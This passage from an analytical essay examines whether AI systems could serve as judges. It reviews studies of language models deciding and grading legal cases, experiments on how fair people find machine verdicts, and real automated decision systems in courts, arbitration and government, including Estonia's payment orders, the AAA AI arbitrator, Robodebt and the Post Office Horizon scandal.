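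James Grimmelmann, Benjamin Sobel and David Stein doubt that persuasive writing can show that a model has judged properly. In *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026), they argue that society accepts judges' opinions because those opinions represent a principled process of working from legal sources to a conclusion. They say experiments have shown that language models can produce persuasive legal writing without that process. Their argument resembles Ebrahimi Afrouzi's objection to Volokh's test and is open to the same reply about human judges.

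Models may also be easy to persuade. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) examines how far legal argument sways models deciding legal questions. According to Scottish Legal News' *Study: AI judges risk being too persuadable*, the quality of the arguments influenced every major model in the tests. Some influence is desirable, because a judge whom no argument could move would not be adjudicating in Fuller's sense. But the side with the more expensive lawyers could win more often than it should, as also happens in human courts. To show that machines are worse, researchers would have to give human judges the same good and bad briefs.

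Some researchers use models to grade other models' answers. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) tested this with cases from the European Court of Human Rights, using GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro as graders. The three models agreed with one another on how comprehensive the answers were far more than three human graders did, scoring 0.41 against 0.09 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Yet each model's grades correlated only weakly with the human consensus.

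The researchers sum this up as "reliability is not validity", a good warning for anyone who hopes that rival models on a panel would catch one another's mistakes. But the result is weaker evidence against the models than it looks, because if the human graders hardly agreed among themselves, their consensus was mostly noise, and even a perfect grader would have struggled to match it. The models matched the human graders 96–98% of the time on the simpler question of whether something occurred in an answer.

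At the end of his lecture, Posner said that if a case is so close that it could go either way, "I want a human to flip the coin so we can ..." Kieffaber would be content for a machine to flip it. No experiment of this kind could settle their disagreement, because both outcomes are equally defensible and the dispute is about who should choose between them. The experimenters had to decide who would judge before they could begin. In the car accident study, for instance, GPT-5 applied the law without a mistake, but the researchers had assigned it the role of judge by telling each participant to imagine being one in Wyoming or South Dakota.

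## Experiments and surveys on whether people accept machine verdicts

A machine could apply the law to the village land perfectly and still not end the dispute, because the losing families might keep ploughing the fields they had lost. Police could remove them, but a court that needed police to enforce every ruling would settle few disputes. Psychologists have found that people obey the law partly because they think its procedures are fair, so most research on whether people accept machine judges measures how fair people think those judges are.

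### The fairness gap

Later researchers have mostly built on the experiments in *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022). Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia gave 1,710 people, sampled to resemble the American population, one story each about a man called John Smith. John wanted a refund for a $2,500 camera with a smudged lens, bail on a drugs charge, or a lighter sentence for a bank robbery in which a teller died of a heart attack. He lost in every story. Either a human or an algorithm made the decision, and the stories described both as highly competent. The stories also varied in whether John had a hearing and whether anyone could work out how much each factor had counted. In a hearing before the algorithm, John spoke to a computer that transcribed his words.

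On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated the algorithm's procedure 0.47 points less fair than the human's. In a second experiment, which had 5,086 participants and used only the bail story, the gap was 0.58 points.

In that second experiment, a hearing raised the fairness rating by 0.29 and an understandable decision raised it by 0.30, which together equal the human judges' lead over the algorithm. But both features helped human judges about as much as they helped the algorithm, so an algorithm that offered both was rated only about as fair as a human judge who offered neither. That may be good enough for someone whose alternative is an official who decides from documents alone and explains nothing, but it offers little to someone who would otherwise have had a proper trial.

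The gap is also smaller than "people reject robot judges" suggests. In the bail experiment, the algorithm averaged about 4.2, just above the middle of the scale, and the human about 4.8. The kind of case made a bigger difference. The algorithm that gave John the maximum sentence scored 4.4, while the human arbitrator who refused his refund scored only 3.6. Perhaps participants thought John deserved his money back and a bank robber deserved prison. If so, the ratings partly measure whether people liked the result.

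Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia also tried to explain the gap. They estimated that 29% of it came from a belief that the algorithm was less accurate, 27% from a belief that it was less thorough, and only 2% from a feeling that John had less opportunity to make his case. They conclude that the gap could shrink or even reverse as machines prove more accurate. That conclusion is less secure than their main finding because it depends on assumptions about cause and effect that they could not test. By their estimate, about 70% of the gap would remain if people thought the algorithm and the human equally accurate. Participants also rated the algorithm as less accurate than the human even though they had just read that it was highly accurate. Even perfect accuracy would help only if people believed in it.

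### Adding a human

A follow-up study, *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026), added a human judge who sees the algorithm's recommendation and then makes the final decision. Across two experiments with 7,651 participants, this closed the fairness gap even when the judge barely reviewed the recommendation. An earlier version of the research, described in Tinbergen Institute's *Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap* (2025), compared thorough and brief reviews and found that a brief one was enough. *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges* (Demir, Rose and colleagues, 2026) also found that people rated hybrid decisions much like human ones.

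Chen and colleagues warn that this makes "human-washing" possible, where token oversight could make a bad system look legitimate. In the village, the state could hire a retired judge to spend two minutes on each of the machine's rulings. More families would then think their result fair, even if every result stayed the same.

Fine, Berthelot and Marsh (2025) found in *Public Perceptions of Judges’ Use of AI Tools in Courtroom Decision-Making* that people rate judges lower for using AI. Their 1,800 American participants, equal numbers of them Black, Hispanic and White, read about a judge deciding bail or a sentence. The judge relied on expertise alone, on expertise and an AI tool, or entirely on the tool.

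| What the judge relied on | Legitimacy (1 to 5) | Fairness of procedure (1 to 5) | Word score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | 3.32 | 3.44 | 7.20 |
| Expertise and AI | 3.24 | 3.35 | 5.59 |
| AI only | 3.14 | 3.21 | 1.41 |

For the word score, participants chose words that fitted the story. Each positive word, such as "honesty", added a point, and each negative word, such as "biased", subtracted one. This score fell sharply when the judge relied on AI alone, but the legitimacy score hardly changed. This is probably because most of the legitimacy questions were about judges in general, such as whether "judges are fair and impartial", and one story about one judge will not change many people's minds about that. The word score probably better reflects what participants thought of the judge in the story.

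A person still issued the ruling in each of these cases, yet the results are hard to reconcile with the finding that a brief human review is enough. People may be judging the procedure separately from the judge, so a procedure that includes a human can seem fair even when that human seems lazy for leaving the work to software. That does not explain why judges who combined AI with their own expertise also scored slightly lower. The safest conclusion is that human involvement repairs most, but perhaps not all, of the damage from using AI.

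Giving better reasons may help too. Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, asked 4,250 people in Germany about official decisions on a refugee's request to move near his sister, a daycare place and admission to a university course. Some participants saw no reasons, some saw only a statement that the decision followed the "applicable regulations", and others saw how the rule applied to the person concerned. Individual reasons made both human and automated decisions seem fairer, but they helped the automated ones more and in some cases effectively closed the fairness gap between the two. In the bail experiment, an understandable decision had helped humans and machines equally. The results may differ because participants in the bail experiment were only told that someone could follow the reasoning, while the German participants could read it.

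The researchers wrote the reasons themselves, so the experiment tested how people respond to a good explanation, not whether a machine can give a true one. Arbitrus, which picks a winner before writing its opinion, could presumably benefit from the same effect.

### Which cases, which verdicts, which courts

Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia found no reliable sign that people minded a machine judge more when prison was at stake than when a camera refund was, but their first experiment was too small to rule out a difference. The gap between human and machine judges was 0.35 points for the refund, 0.41 for bail and 0.56 for the sentence, and with about 550 people reading each story, that rise could be chance. The stories also differed in both the stakes and the kind of question. In Japan, Fujita and Watamura, in *Psychological features of dispute content and public acceptance of AI*, asked about 46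 kinds of legal dispute and found that acceptance varied systematically with the subject of the dispute.

*When humans hesitate, do we trust AI?* describes an experiment on moral judgements in which participants showed no general preference for humans or for AI. Whether they accepted the AI's judgement depended on what it was and on what the human had said instead. The researchers tentatively suggest that people are quicker to suspect prejudice or hostility when a human makes a questionable judgement than when a machine does. If so, someone who controlled the machine might use it to push through an unpopular ruling.

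People who rate machine judges as less fair than human judges do not necessarily give the machines' opinions less weight. In the mock-jury experiments reported in *Judges versus artificial intelligence in juror decision-making in criminal trials*, participants received conflicting sentencing recommendations from a human judge and an AI system. *Legal Evidence–Authority Dissociation in juror judgment*, which reanalyses the data, reports that mitigating circumstances changed the sentences participants chose, but that which recommendation came from the judge had no significant effect. This does not show that participants gave the judge and the AI equal weight, but it suggests that fairness ratings may be a poor guide to what people will do.

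Distrust of the local courts could matter most in the village, because it was why the families turned to a machine. None of these experiments directly varied trust in the courts, but several compared groups that tend to have different experiences with them. The review *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) describes a 2024 American study by Kim and Peng in which people generally preferred human judges, but members of racial and ethnic minorities approved of AI judges more than the majority did. The early version of the hybrid experiment found a smaller fairness gap among Black participants than among White ones. In the final version, human review closed the gap completely for White and for conservative participants but only partly for Black liberals, perhaps because human review is less reassuring to people who doubt human judges.

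A smaller gap may reflect a low opinion of the human court rather than enthusiasm for machines. Fine and colleagues interpret their results as showing that Black participants were more open to AI. However, those participants rated judges' legitimacy slightly higher overall, and the effect of using AI on legitimacy ratings did not differ significantly between groups.

Almost all of this research comes from rich countries. One exception is a nationally representative experiment in Kenya by Brian Flanagan and colleagues. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Kenya Survey*, Kenyans saw an AI law clerk's influence on a case as no less legitimate than a human clerk's. A clerk only assists the judge, so this result doesn't show whether Kenyans would accept a machine as the judge.

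### A machine with no appeal

Researchers have hardly tested how people would react if a machine's ruling were final, as the boldest proposals would make it. In the closest experiment, *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2026), 1,919 American job seekers saw pairs of hiring systems and chose which they would rather face. Each system wrongly rejected 10%, 20% or 30% of qualified applicants, and its other features varied at random. The table shows how much each change raised the chance that people chose a system.

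| Change to the system | Increase, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| A human decides after AI suggestions, instead of AI alone | 28.7 |
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% | 28.5 |
| A human will review a rejection on request (appeal) | 15.6 |
| Applicants can ask for a human from the start | 12.9 |
| The system gives a meaningful explanation | 12.8 |
| An independent body audits it for bias | 6.8 |

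The study's main question was why people want an appeal. If they want it only to correct mistakes, they should want it more when there are more mistakes to correct. Suppose appeals reverse half of all wrongful rejections. An appeal would then help 5 in every 100 qualified applicants if the system wrongly rejects 10% of them, and 15 if it wrongly rejects 30%. Given how much participants valued lower error rates, those ten extra reversals should have made the appeal about 14 points more attractive. But its value barely changed, and Wang and colleagues could rule out a change of more than 3 points.

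This is some evidence, though not conclusive, that people would want an appeal even from a very accurate machine. If so, accuracy may not be enough to make finality acceptable. The researchers did not say how often appeals succeeded, so participants may have expected an employer with a bad system to run bad appeals. They may also have counted up attractive features without considering how one affected another. No system in the experiment had an error rate below 10%, and some participants might have considered an appeal pointless if told that a machine never erred. Preferring a system with an appeal also does not mean that someone would defy a ruling without one.

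*Accuracy and the Robot Judge* (Hasday, 2025) describes tests in American minor league baseball of a radar system that decides whether a pitch is a ball or a strike. Human umpires get about 8% of these calls wrong. Nearly everyone, including the system's critics, agrees that it is more accurate, but some still object to it, and one wrote that baseball is "better off living with missed calls". People therefore sometimes reject a machine without doubting its accuracy, though the evidence here is a few newspaper columns, which is too little to tell how common this is.

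In one version of the baseball test, a human umpire makes the calls and teams can challenge a limited number of them, which the machine then decides. The machine has the final say here, whereas most proposals for human review would let people appeal its decisions to a human. People may accept this more easily because the question is where a ball went. Even so, they disagree about the standard. A pitch that just clips the bottom of the strike zone is a strike under the written rule, but umpires usually call it a ball, and players expect that. A machine that applies the written rule exactly can therefore upset people who thought they knew the rule.

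### How the question changes the answer

People's answers to surveys about AI in the courts depend heavily on how the questions are asked. In December 2025, the National Center for State Courts published a survey of 1,000 registered voters in the United States. According to Law360's *Judges On AI*, respondents chose which of two statements came closer to their views, and 51% picked the one that began "AI will hurt state courts by increasing the risk of mistakes". That statement also mentioned making things harder for people, so someone who agreed with only half of it still had to choose. With a sample of that size, the true share among registered voters could easily be 48% or 54%.

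*Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (2026) appears to report the opposite result. Respondents rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that the benefits of using AI for legal mediation "outweigh the risks", and the average was 3.28, slightly towards agreement. But people tend to agree with survey statements, and this one was favourable to AI. A mediator also only helps the parties reach their own agreement and cannot impose one. When the same study asked whether AI recommendations in general were trustworthy, fair and unbiased, the average was 2.92, slightly towards disagreement.

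Older polls have a similar limit. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* cites a 2018 Pew Research Center survey in which 56% of Americans said using automated risk scores for people up for parole was unacceptable and 42% said it was acceptable. That question was about a score that helps officials decide. None of these surveys asked whether people would obey a machine whose ruling was final.

A villager might say no if a pollster asked whether a computer should decide who owns her land, but yes if asked whether she would rather have an impartial system that had read every deed decide than the courts of the state that took the land. Her answers would be consistent, because the second question includes the alternative.

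The same point helps explain why the research seems to disagree about how much people object to machines. In the fairness experiments, each person saw either a human or a machine, with nothing to compare it to, and ratings of the two differed by about half a point on a seven-point scale. The job seekers saw two systems side by side, and having a human decide mattered to them as much as removing two-thirds of the wrongful rejections. A country choosing whether to adopt Judge.AI would be in the job seekers' position, because people would know what they were giving up. Twenty years later, when few could remember a human court, people's reactions might be closer to those in the fairness experiments.

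### What acceptance can prove

Acceptance matters because defenders of machine judges want disputes to end, and on Raz's theory a judge whom nobody follows cannot coordinate anyone. But a national average is weak evidence of whether a particular dispute will end. If 90% of the country thinks the machine's ruling on the village is fair, and the other 10% includes every family that has to leave its house, the dispute is likely to continue. The experiments mostly asked bystanders about a fictional man's case, and people who had just lost an orchard might react quite differently.

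Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia suggest that people's sense of fairness may also matter for its own sake, and that the gap in perceived fairness is therefore a reason, though not a decisive one, to keep human judges. That seems right, but a reason to choose one procedure over another does not show that either judge has a right to rule. A poll also cannot test Estlund's acceptability requirement, which does not depend on whether anyone has actually agreed.

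A power can be wrongful even if people accept it. The villagers' grandparents may have thought the state was entitled to take their land because officials had always told them so, but their belief would not have made the seizure legitimate. People can also reject a rightful power, as when a properly constituted court orders the return of land to a hated minority and most of the district is furious. Flórez Rojas (2025), in *Algocracy in the Judiciary*, argues that legal legitimacy depends on both normative correctness and social acceptance. This explains why good verdicts alone are not enough, but if acceptance is strictly necessary, the district could take away the court's right to protect the minority by staying angry.

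The experiments give the best reason not to treat acceptance as proof. Even a minimal review by a human closed the gap in perceived fairness, though such a review need not change any ruling. Wang and colleagues also cite older research in which people thought a procedure fairer when they could speak, even if they spoke too late to affect the decision. Whoever controls the machine could therefore raise its approval by holding hearings and ignoring them. By Fuller's test, a machine that ruled without regard to its hearings would not be adjudicating.

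## Automated judgement in courts, arbitration and public offices

Most of the experiments on acceptance asked people to imagine a machine judge, but courts, arbitrators and government departments already use automated systems on real disputes. Some of these systems draft whole judgments, though a person still issues the decision in nearly every case. The exceptions are narrow, and the best-known reports that a country has replaced its judges with machines are mistaken or unproven.

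### Has China handed its cases to machines?

Mystal (2026), in *What Happens When “Your Honor” Is a Robot?*, reports that the Chinese government claims AI adjudicates millions of cases a year. He adds that litigants accept 98% of the rulings without appealing. If both claims were true, China's experience would largely answer whether people will put up with machine judges.

The 98% figure seems to come from reports about China's internet courts, which hear online disputes entirely over the internet. *JudgeGPT* (Ferrari, Narang and Chien, 2025) gives it with the same averages that Mystal quotes, 40 days for a case and 37 minutes for a hearing. But the figure covers those courts' rulings in general, and the parties there communicate with human judges by text or audio, so it is not evidence that people accept verdicts from a machine.

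The "millions" may have a similar origin. According to The Watchers' *China unveils digital courts with AI judges and verdicts via apps* (2019), the messaging platform WeChat had by then handled more than three million legal cases. A court can handle a case through WeChat by letting the parties upload evidence and sign documents on their phones while a human judge decides it. The robed avatar that officials showed journalists in Hangzhou that year also did less than the headlines suggested. Courthouse News describes it asking, in a pretrial meeting, whether the defendant objected to a piece of evidence, a question a clerk could have read from a script.

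China's senior judges describe a limited role for AI. *Chinese Supreme Court judge says AI efficient in assisting courts* (Yoo, 2025) reports that Liu Guixiang of the Supreme People's Court, the country's highest court, said AI assists judges and does not decide cases. In March 2026 the court's president, Zhang Jun, told the national legislature that only judges can bear judicial responsibility, according to Caixin's *Two Sessions* (2026). These statements are hard to reconcile with the idea that the Chinese government boasts of machine verdicts, though they don't prove that every judge reads the case file.

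Ferrari and colleagues concede that nobody knows how far Chinese decisions in general depend on AI. They repeat another article's claim that a "robojudge" can decide certain e-commerce, product liability and copyright disputes. They also mention a case that Xiao Zhi, an AI court assistant in Hangzhou, helped to take from start to finish in under 30 minutes, but they don't explain what the human judge did in that time.

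The weaker claim that AI puts pressure on Chinese judges has better support. *AI for China's Courts* (Sprick, 2026) describes Faxin, the language model that the Supreme People's Court introduced in November 2024. According to Ferrari and colleagues, the system alerts a supervisor whenever a judge's decision differs from its recommendation, and the record counts in the judge's performance review. Suppose a county judge thinks a tenant should win and the software recommends the landlord. She can still rule for the tenant, but she knows that the disagreement may count against her. She will also be held responsible for the ruling whichever side she chooses, while the people who designed the software will not.

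Satterthwaite (2025), the United Nations Special Rapporteur on the independence of judges and lawyers, warns in *Artificial intelligence in judicial systems* that AI tools that make recommendations to judges may increase political oversight of Chinese courts. Whoever sets the model's recommendations could push thousands of judges' rulings in one direction without dismissing any of the judges. The effect may also grow, since courts will train later models on rulings that earlier models influenced.

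The courts themselves emphasise speed. Zheng (2026), in *AI helped Shenzhen judges handle cases 50% faster*, reports that judges in Shenzhen, helped by the system, averaged 744 cases each in 2025 (about three every working day), 249 more than in 2024, and that dozens of other cities will adopt it. The comparison doesn't show how much of the increase came from the software, or whether the judgments got better or worse.

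### Estonia's payment orders

Estonia is the other country commonly credited with machine judges. In 2019 *Wired* reported that the Estonian Ministry of Justice had asked the government's chief data officer to design a "robot judge" for small claims. The World Economic Forum repeated the story in *Estonia is building a 'robot judge' to help clear a legal backlog* (2019), and Mystal was still repeating a version of it in 2026. The ministry denied it in *Estonia does not develop AI Judge* (2022), where its spokesperson called the *Wired* article misleading and wrote that no such project, "or even an ambition", had existed in the public sector.

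Estonia has a procedure that comes closer to a machine judge than anything in China. The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *Estonia* (2026) describes how a computer handles money claims of up to €8,000 by generating payment orders from the information the parties supply. Creditors can enforce these orders like judgments. Staff at one county court check matters such as jurisdiction and whether the papers reached the debtor. In 2022 the ministry estimated that about half of all civil cases went through the department that runs the procedure.

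The program does not weigh evidence or choose between two accounts of what happened. If a debtor objects in time, the claim leaves the procedure and an ordinary court can then hear it, so the order binds only people who do not object. This is a sensible way to collect undisputed debts, such as an unpaid phone bill, and it leaves disputed claims to human judges.

But its fairness depends on whether a debtor's silence counts as consent. A debtor who ignores the letter because she knows she owes the money may meet Simmons's conditions for silent consent, but one who can't understand legal Estonian probably doesn't. The Oxford institute also notes that the official description does not expressly tell the parties that a largely automatic process produces the first decision.

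### Drafting for human judges

Brazil has gone further than most countries in giving its judges AI tools, largely because it has more than 80 million cases awaiting judgment. At the Supreme Court, a system called VICTOR helps identify appeals that raise issues of general importance. Satterthwaite reports that it completes in seconds an assessment that takes a person 44 minutes on average. A civil servant makes the final determination. Newer tools do work closer to judging. The state court of Rio de Janeiro, for example, developed ASSIS, which drafts decisions from the case file and earlier rulings.

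Since 2025, a resolution of Brazil's National Council of Justice has prohibited judges from basing a ruling solely on an AI's output. Judges may use generative AI to summarise documents or help with drafting, but may not ask it what they should decide. Isabela Ferrari, a federal judge and the lead author of *JudgeGPT*, served on the group that drafted the resolution, and her article presents this distinction as firm. It may be hard to apply in practice, because a draft judgment has to favour one side, so a judge who asks only for a draft also receives a suggested outcome.

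American courts are more cautious and much less centralised. The country has some 15,000 to 17,000 state and municipal courts, and Ferrari and colleagues cite a count of more than 50 courts testing AI tools for tasks such as research and document review. The most visible results so far have been mistakes. In October 2025 two federal district judges acknowledged that generative AI had played a part in inaccurate orders from their chambers. Earlier that year, Georgia's Court of Appeals set aside a trial court's order that relied on cases that did not exist. A lawyer on the winning side had prepared the order and the trial judge had signed it, and the false citations were caught only on appeal.

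Software can also affect a case before a judge sees it. Poland uses a program to assign cases to judges at random, but its authorities have not published the code. Satterthwaite describes a single draw that gave one judge 56 cases while others received few or none. A Warsaw court has asked the Court of Justice of the European Union to rule on the system. An uneven draw could result from a fault or from tampering by a government that wants friendly judges for its own cases. Without the code, a litigant cannot easily tell which.

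### The AI arbitrator

Private arbitration looks like the easiest place to introduce a machine judge, because the parties can agree to one. The American Arbitration Association, a non-profit that administers arbitrations, now offers what it calls an AI arbitrator, but a human arbitrator issues every award.

The American Arbitration Association began AI-led arbitration with two-party construction disputes that can be decided from documents, without live witnesses. Its *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), which took effect on 18 February, require both parties to agree to the process. If their contract only names the association, the respondent can still decline after a dispute has arisen and have an ordinary arbitration instead.

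Suppose the builder claims $60,000 for an unpaid extension. She pays $2,500 to file, and each side uploads its arguments and evidence on a fixed timetable. The AI summarises each party's submissions, and the parties can correct the summaries. The AI also picks a human arbitrator from the association's list, though either party can object to that person for bias. It then drafts an award with brief reasons. The arbitrator approves, edits or rewrites the draft and signs the result.

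The parties can check the AI's summary but never see its draft award, according to the American Arbitration Association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator*. A builder who loses her case cannot find out whether the human arbitrator spent two days on it or approved the AI's draft in ten minutes. Experiments by Chen and colleagues suggest that she may think the process fair either way. Publishing how often arbitrators alter the drafts would help outsiders judge how carefully they review them, although a low figure could mean either good drafts or careless arbitrators.

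After the award, a party has ten business days to ask for corrections, and only for clerical, typographical or calculation errors. Courts seldom overturn arbitration awards, so the result is nearly final. The association promises that "the decision—and accountability—stays human", but under its rules the parties cannot sue the arbitrator or the association over the award, or call either to testify about it. Ordinary arbitrators have similar protection, so AI did not create this gap in accountability. Still, in Bovens's terms, the parties have a named human decision-maker but almost no forum that can question that person.

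In October 2025, the association published estimates from early testing that the process is 20–25% faster and at least 35% cheaper, but it had no real awards to confirm this. The tool had still not issued an award as of March 2026, according to Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026). The consent requirement may slow its growth, because a company that expects to lose has little reason to agree to a faster process.

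The association presents human review as permanent, whereas the makers of Arbitrus hope to phase out most human checks. Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026) reported in February that California had moved closer to prohibiting arbitrators from delegating their decisions to generative AI.

### A judge accused of delegating everything

In August 2026, a federal court in Nevada addressed part of the question of what happens if a judge secretly lets a machine decide a case when official policy requires a human judge. In *Phillips v. Parlade*, the plaintiff sued a state judge who had ruled in his case, alleging that she had relied wholly on AI, with no thought of her own.

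American judges are immune from damages claims except for acts that are not judicial in nature and acts taken in the clear absence of all jurisdiction. Phillips argued that both exceptions apply to a judge who hands over the whole decision, because she has not performed a judicial act and has no jurisdiction to let something else decide.

Judge Gloria Navarro dismissed the case. In the passages that Reason quotes, she considers the kind of act, not how the other judge performed it. Issuing a ruling is a normal judicial function, and this ruling concerned a case before that judge. Phillips also cited no authority showing that delegation removes a judge's jurisdiction.

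The court assumed for the sake of argument that the allegation was true, and nobody tested it. The court did not decide whether a judge may lawfully delegate a ruling to AI, or whether such a ruling is valid, so the decision does not give judges permission to do this. Volokh points out in his post on the case that Phillips could still raise the objection on appeal in the state courts, ask a higher state court for an order against the judge, or pursue it in disciplinary proceedings.

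The result is somewhat odd, because immunity exists partly to let judges exercise their own judgement without fear, and Phillips claimed that this judge had exercised none. But an exception for AI would be hard to contain, since anyone who lost a case could allege that the judge had used a chatbot and demand her search history. The stronger reason for accepting immunity is that other remedies remain. They all depend on a human court or disciplinary body above the judge, and Judge.AI would have no such court above it.

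### What official rules forbid

International bodies mostly agree that AI may help judges but should not replace them. Satterthwaite goes furthest, as she considers that the right to an independent and impartial tribunal, which the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights guarantees, requires access to a human judge. She would apply this even to small claims, because a sum that looks trivial to a government may matter a great deal to the claimant.

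The covenant does not say that judges must be human, which its drafters had no reason to specify in 1966. The article *Prawo do bycia sądzonym przez człowieka* ("The right to be judged by a human") argues that the covenant and the European Convention on Human Rights implicitly require a human judge, and that this requirement should be made explicit. That seems a fair reading of what the drafters assumed, but states could reasonably disagree about whether they promised it. A Special Rapporteur's opinion carries weight but does not bind states.

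Judges gave Satterthwaite several reasons for keeping the final decision with humans. Some said that family disputes need sensitivity and an understanding of people, and others said that AI cannot reason. Both are claims about ability, so they would be weaker objections to a machine that never erred, and the second already looks weak for current models. Some judges argued that only a human finding of guilt respects a defendant's dignity. Accuracy would not answer that objection, although Huq's argument against valuing human involvement for its own sake might.

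She also doubts the usual safeguard of having a judge verify the machine's work. Checking everything would cancel the time saved, as Matthias also saw, and a judge who checks less may defer to the machine without noticing. This is a problem for her own position too, since a right to a human judge is worth less if that judge mostly approves the machine's drafts.

The United Nations Educational, Scientific and Cultural Organization (UNESCO) published guidelines on AI for courts and tribunals in December 2025. They likewise treat AI as support for human judges, but no court has to adopt them. Many courts previously had no guidance on AI. In a 2023 UNESCO survey, up to 44% of judges and other court professionals had used AI for work, but only 9% said their organisation had issued guidance.

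The European Union's AI Act is binding law, but it regulates AI in courts more than it forbids it. The Act treats any system that helps a judicial authority interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a case, as high-risk. Developers of these systems must meet requirements such as documentation and human oversight, which the EU is phasing in. The Act's preamble states that final decisions must remain a "human-driven activity", but the preamble guides interpretation and does not create a prohibition by itself. The Act does ban some uses, including predicting from profiling alone that a person will commit a crime.

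In India, some of the strictest rules come from individual high courts. In July 2025, Kerala's High Court adopted a policy that prohibits its district judges from using AI to reach any finding or judgment. Like Brazil's resolution, the policy is hard to enforce because a judge can break it alone in her chambers. *Phillips v. Parlade* suggests that a litigant may find it hard to prove that a judge has done so.

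### Robodebt

Government offices make far more decisions about people than courts do, and most of those decisions attract little attention. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, used tax records to look for welfare overpayments. A person's benefit depended on her income in each fortnight, but the tax office often had only a total for the year. The scheme divided that total evenly across the fortnights and treated any mismatch with the person's own reports as a sign of overpayment.

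For example, suppose a cook earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost her job and lived on benefits for the second half. She correctly reported that she was earning nothing. Averaging spreads her earnings over the year's 26 fortnights, at A$1,000 each, so she appears to have concealed A$13,000 while on benefits. The department writes to her, and unless she can produce her old payslips, it demands money she does not owe.

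The program did its arithmetic correctly, so a more accurate computer would have sent the cook the same letter. The standard was at fault, because the law required the department to establish what someone earned in a particular fortnight, and an average cannot show that. Officials had previously treated a mismatch as a reason to investigate and often obtained records from employers. Robodebt left that work to the recipients, some of whom had to account for jobs they had left years before.

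People could contest their debts, first within the department and then before the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, an independent body that reviewed government decisions. From 2017, tribunal members ruled in individual cases that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The department did not appeal or change the scheme, and it sent the same kind of letter to thousands of other people. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so other recipients had no easy way to learn of them.

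Victoria Legal Aid, a publicly funded legal service, then helped recipients to sue in the Federal Court. In the first case, the department reduced Madeleine Masterton's debt to zero before the court could rule on the method. In the second, Deanna Amato challenged a debt for which the government had already taken her tax refund. In November 2019 the government conceded that the debt had no proper basis, and the court declared the same.

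When Justice Bernard Murphy approved the settlement of a class action in 2021, he found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. It had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. The government refunded the money and cancelled the outstanding debts, and the settlement added A$112 million, including legal costs. In 2023 a royal commission, a public inquiry with power to compel evidence, found that government lawyers had warned about averaging as early as 2014. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million to settle a further claim, which the commission's findings had helped support.

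Robodebt resembles the invented example in which a machine's mistakes all fall on one group. People could appeal throughout, but individual appeals did not stop the scheme, because the department could concede each case and carry on. A court ruling on the method itself stopped it.

### Horizon

Britain's Post Office scandal took much longer to correct, even though every conviction came from a human court. From 1999 the Post Office installed Horizon, an accounting system made by Fujitsu, in its branches. Subpostmasters, the self-employed people who run most of those branches, began to see shortfalls they could not explain. The Post Office held them responsible under their contracts, and many paid from their savings. It also privately prosecuted hundreds of them for theft, fraud or false accounting.

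One of them was Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey. In 2010 a jury convicted her of stealing about £74,000. She was pregnant when a judge sentenced her to 15 months in prison.

Misra challenged Horizon at her trial with the help of an expert. But English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless someone produced evidence that it was not, and the Post Office and Fujitsu held most of that evidence. The Post Office failed to disclose what it knew about the system's faults. It told some subpostmasters that nobody else was having problems, and it maintained for years that nobody outside a branch could alter the branch's accounts. The Post Office also investigated the loss, controlled the records and ran the prosecution, even though it was the party trying to recover the money.

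A group of 555 people, led by the former subpostmaster Alan Bates, sued the Post Office over Horizon in the High Court. In December 2019 Mr Justice Fraser ruled that bugs had caused shortfalls in branch accounts and that Fujitsu staff could change the accounts remotely. The Post Office had agreed a few days earlier to pay the group £57.75 million, most of which went on legal and funding costs. The Criminal Cases Review Commission, an independent body, then sent dozens of convictions back to the courts. In April 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 of them, including Misra's, and upheld three.

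Appeals were still slow. By the start of 2024 the courts had quashed about 100 of more than 900 convictions, and many subpostmasters had not appealed, some because they no longer trusted the courts. After a television drama caused a public outcry, Parliament quashed most of the rest by statute in May 2024. The Act covered England, Wales and Northern Ireland, and Scotland passed its own. Any conviction that met certain conditions, including ones on the type of offence and the dates, was quashed without a court reviewing the individual case.

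Ministers accepted that the Act would probably clear some people who had stolen, and that it was unusual for Parliament to overturn court decisions. A pardon would have caused less constitutional difficulty, but it would have lifted only the penalties and left the convictions in place. By June 2025 the government had paid about £1 billion in redress to more than 7,000 people. The public inquiry reported the next month that at least 13 people might have killed themselves as a result of the scandal.

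A perfectly accurate accounting system would have prevented most of the Horizon convictions, but Robodebt would have harmed the same people even if its arithmetic had been perfect. Both scandals ended when outsiders forced the responsible organisation to produce its records or defend its method, and bodies that had not built the program then reversed the results. Horizon also shows that a human judge may add little if he cannot examine the machine's output.

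Neither program had the final word, and no other system in use has had final authority over everything a machine judge might decide. We therefore cannot observe how such a judge would behave or how a country would live under it. If a court of last resort had been a machine that accepted Horizon's figures, the convictions might still stand, and we might not know that anything was wrong with them. But both programs were far cruder than current AI, and a capable machine judge might have requested the bug reports that Misra never received. The public record is also a poor guide to how often automated decisions go wrong, because it includes only the failures that somebody exposed.

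### Grok

Some people already use a chatbot as an arbiter, though no law or contract requires it. On the social network X, a user who doubts a post can tag Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, and ask whether the post is true. Grok replies publicly. Neither side has to accept the answer, so Grok is not a machine judge, but its reply can embarrass the losing side in front of thousands of people.

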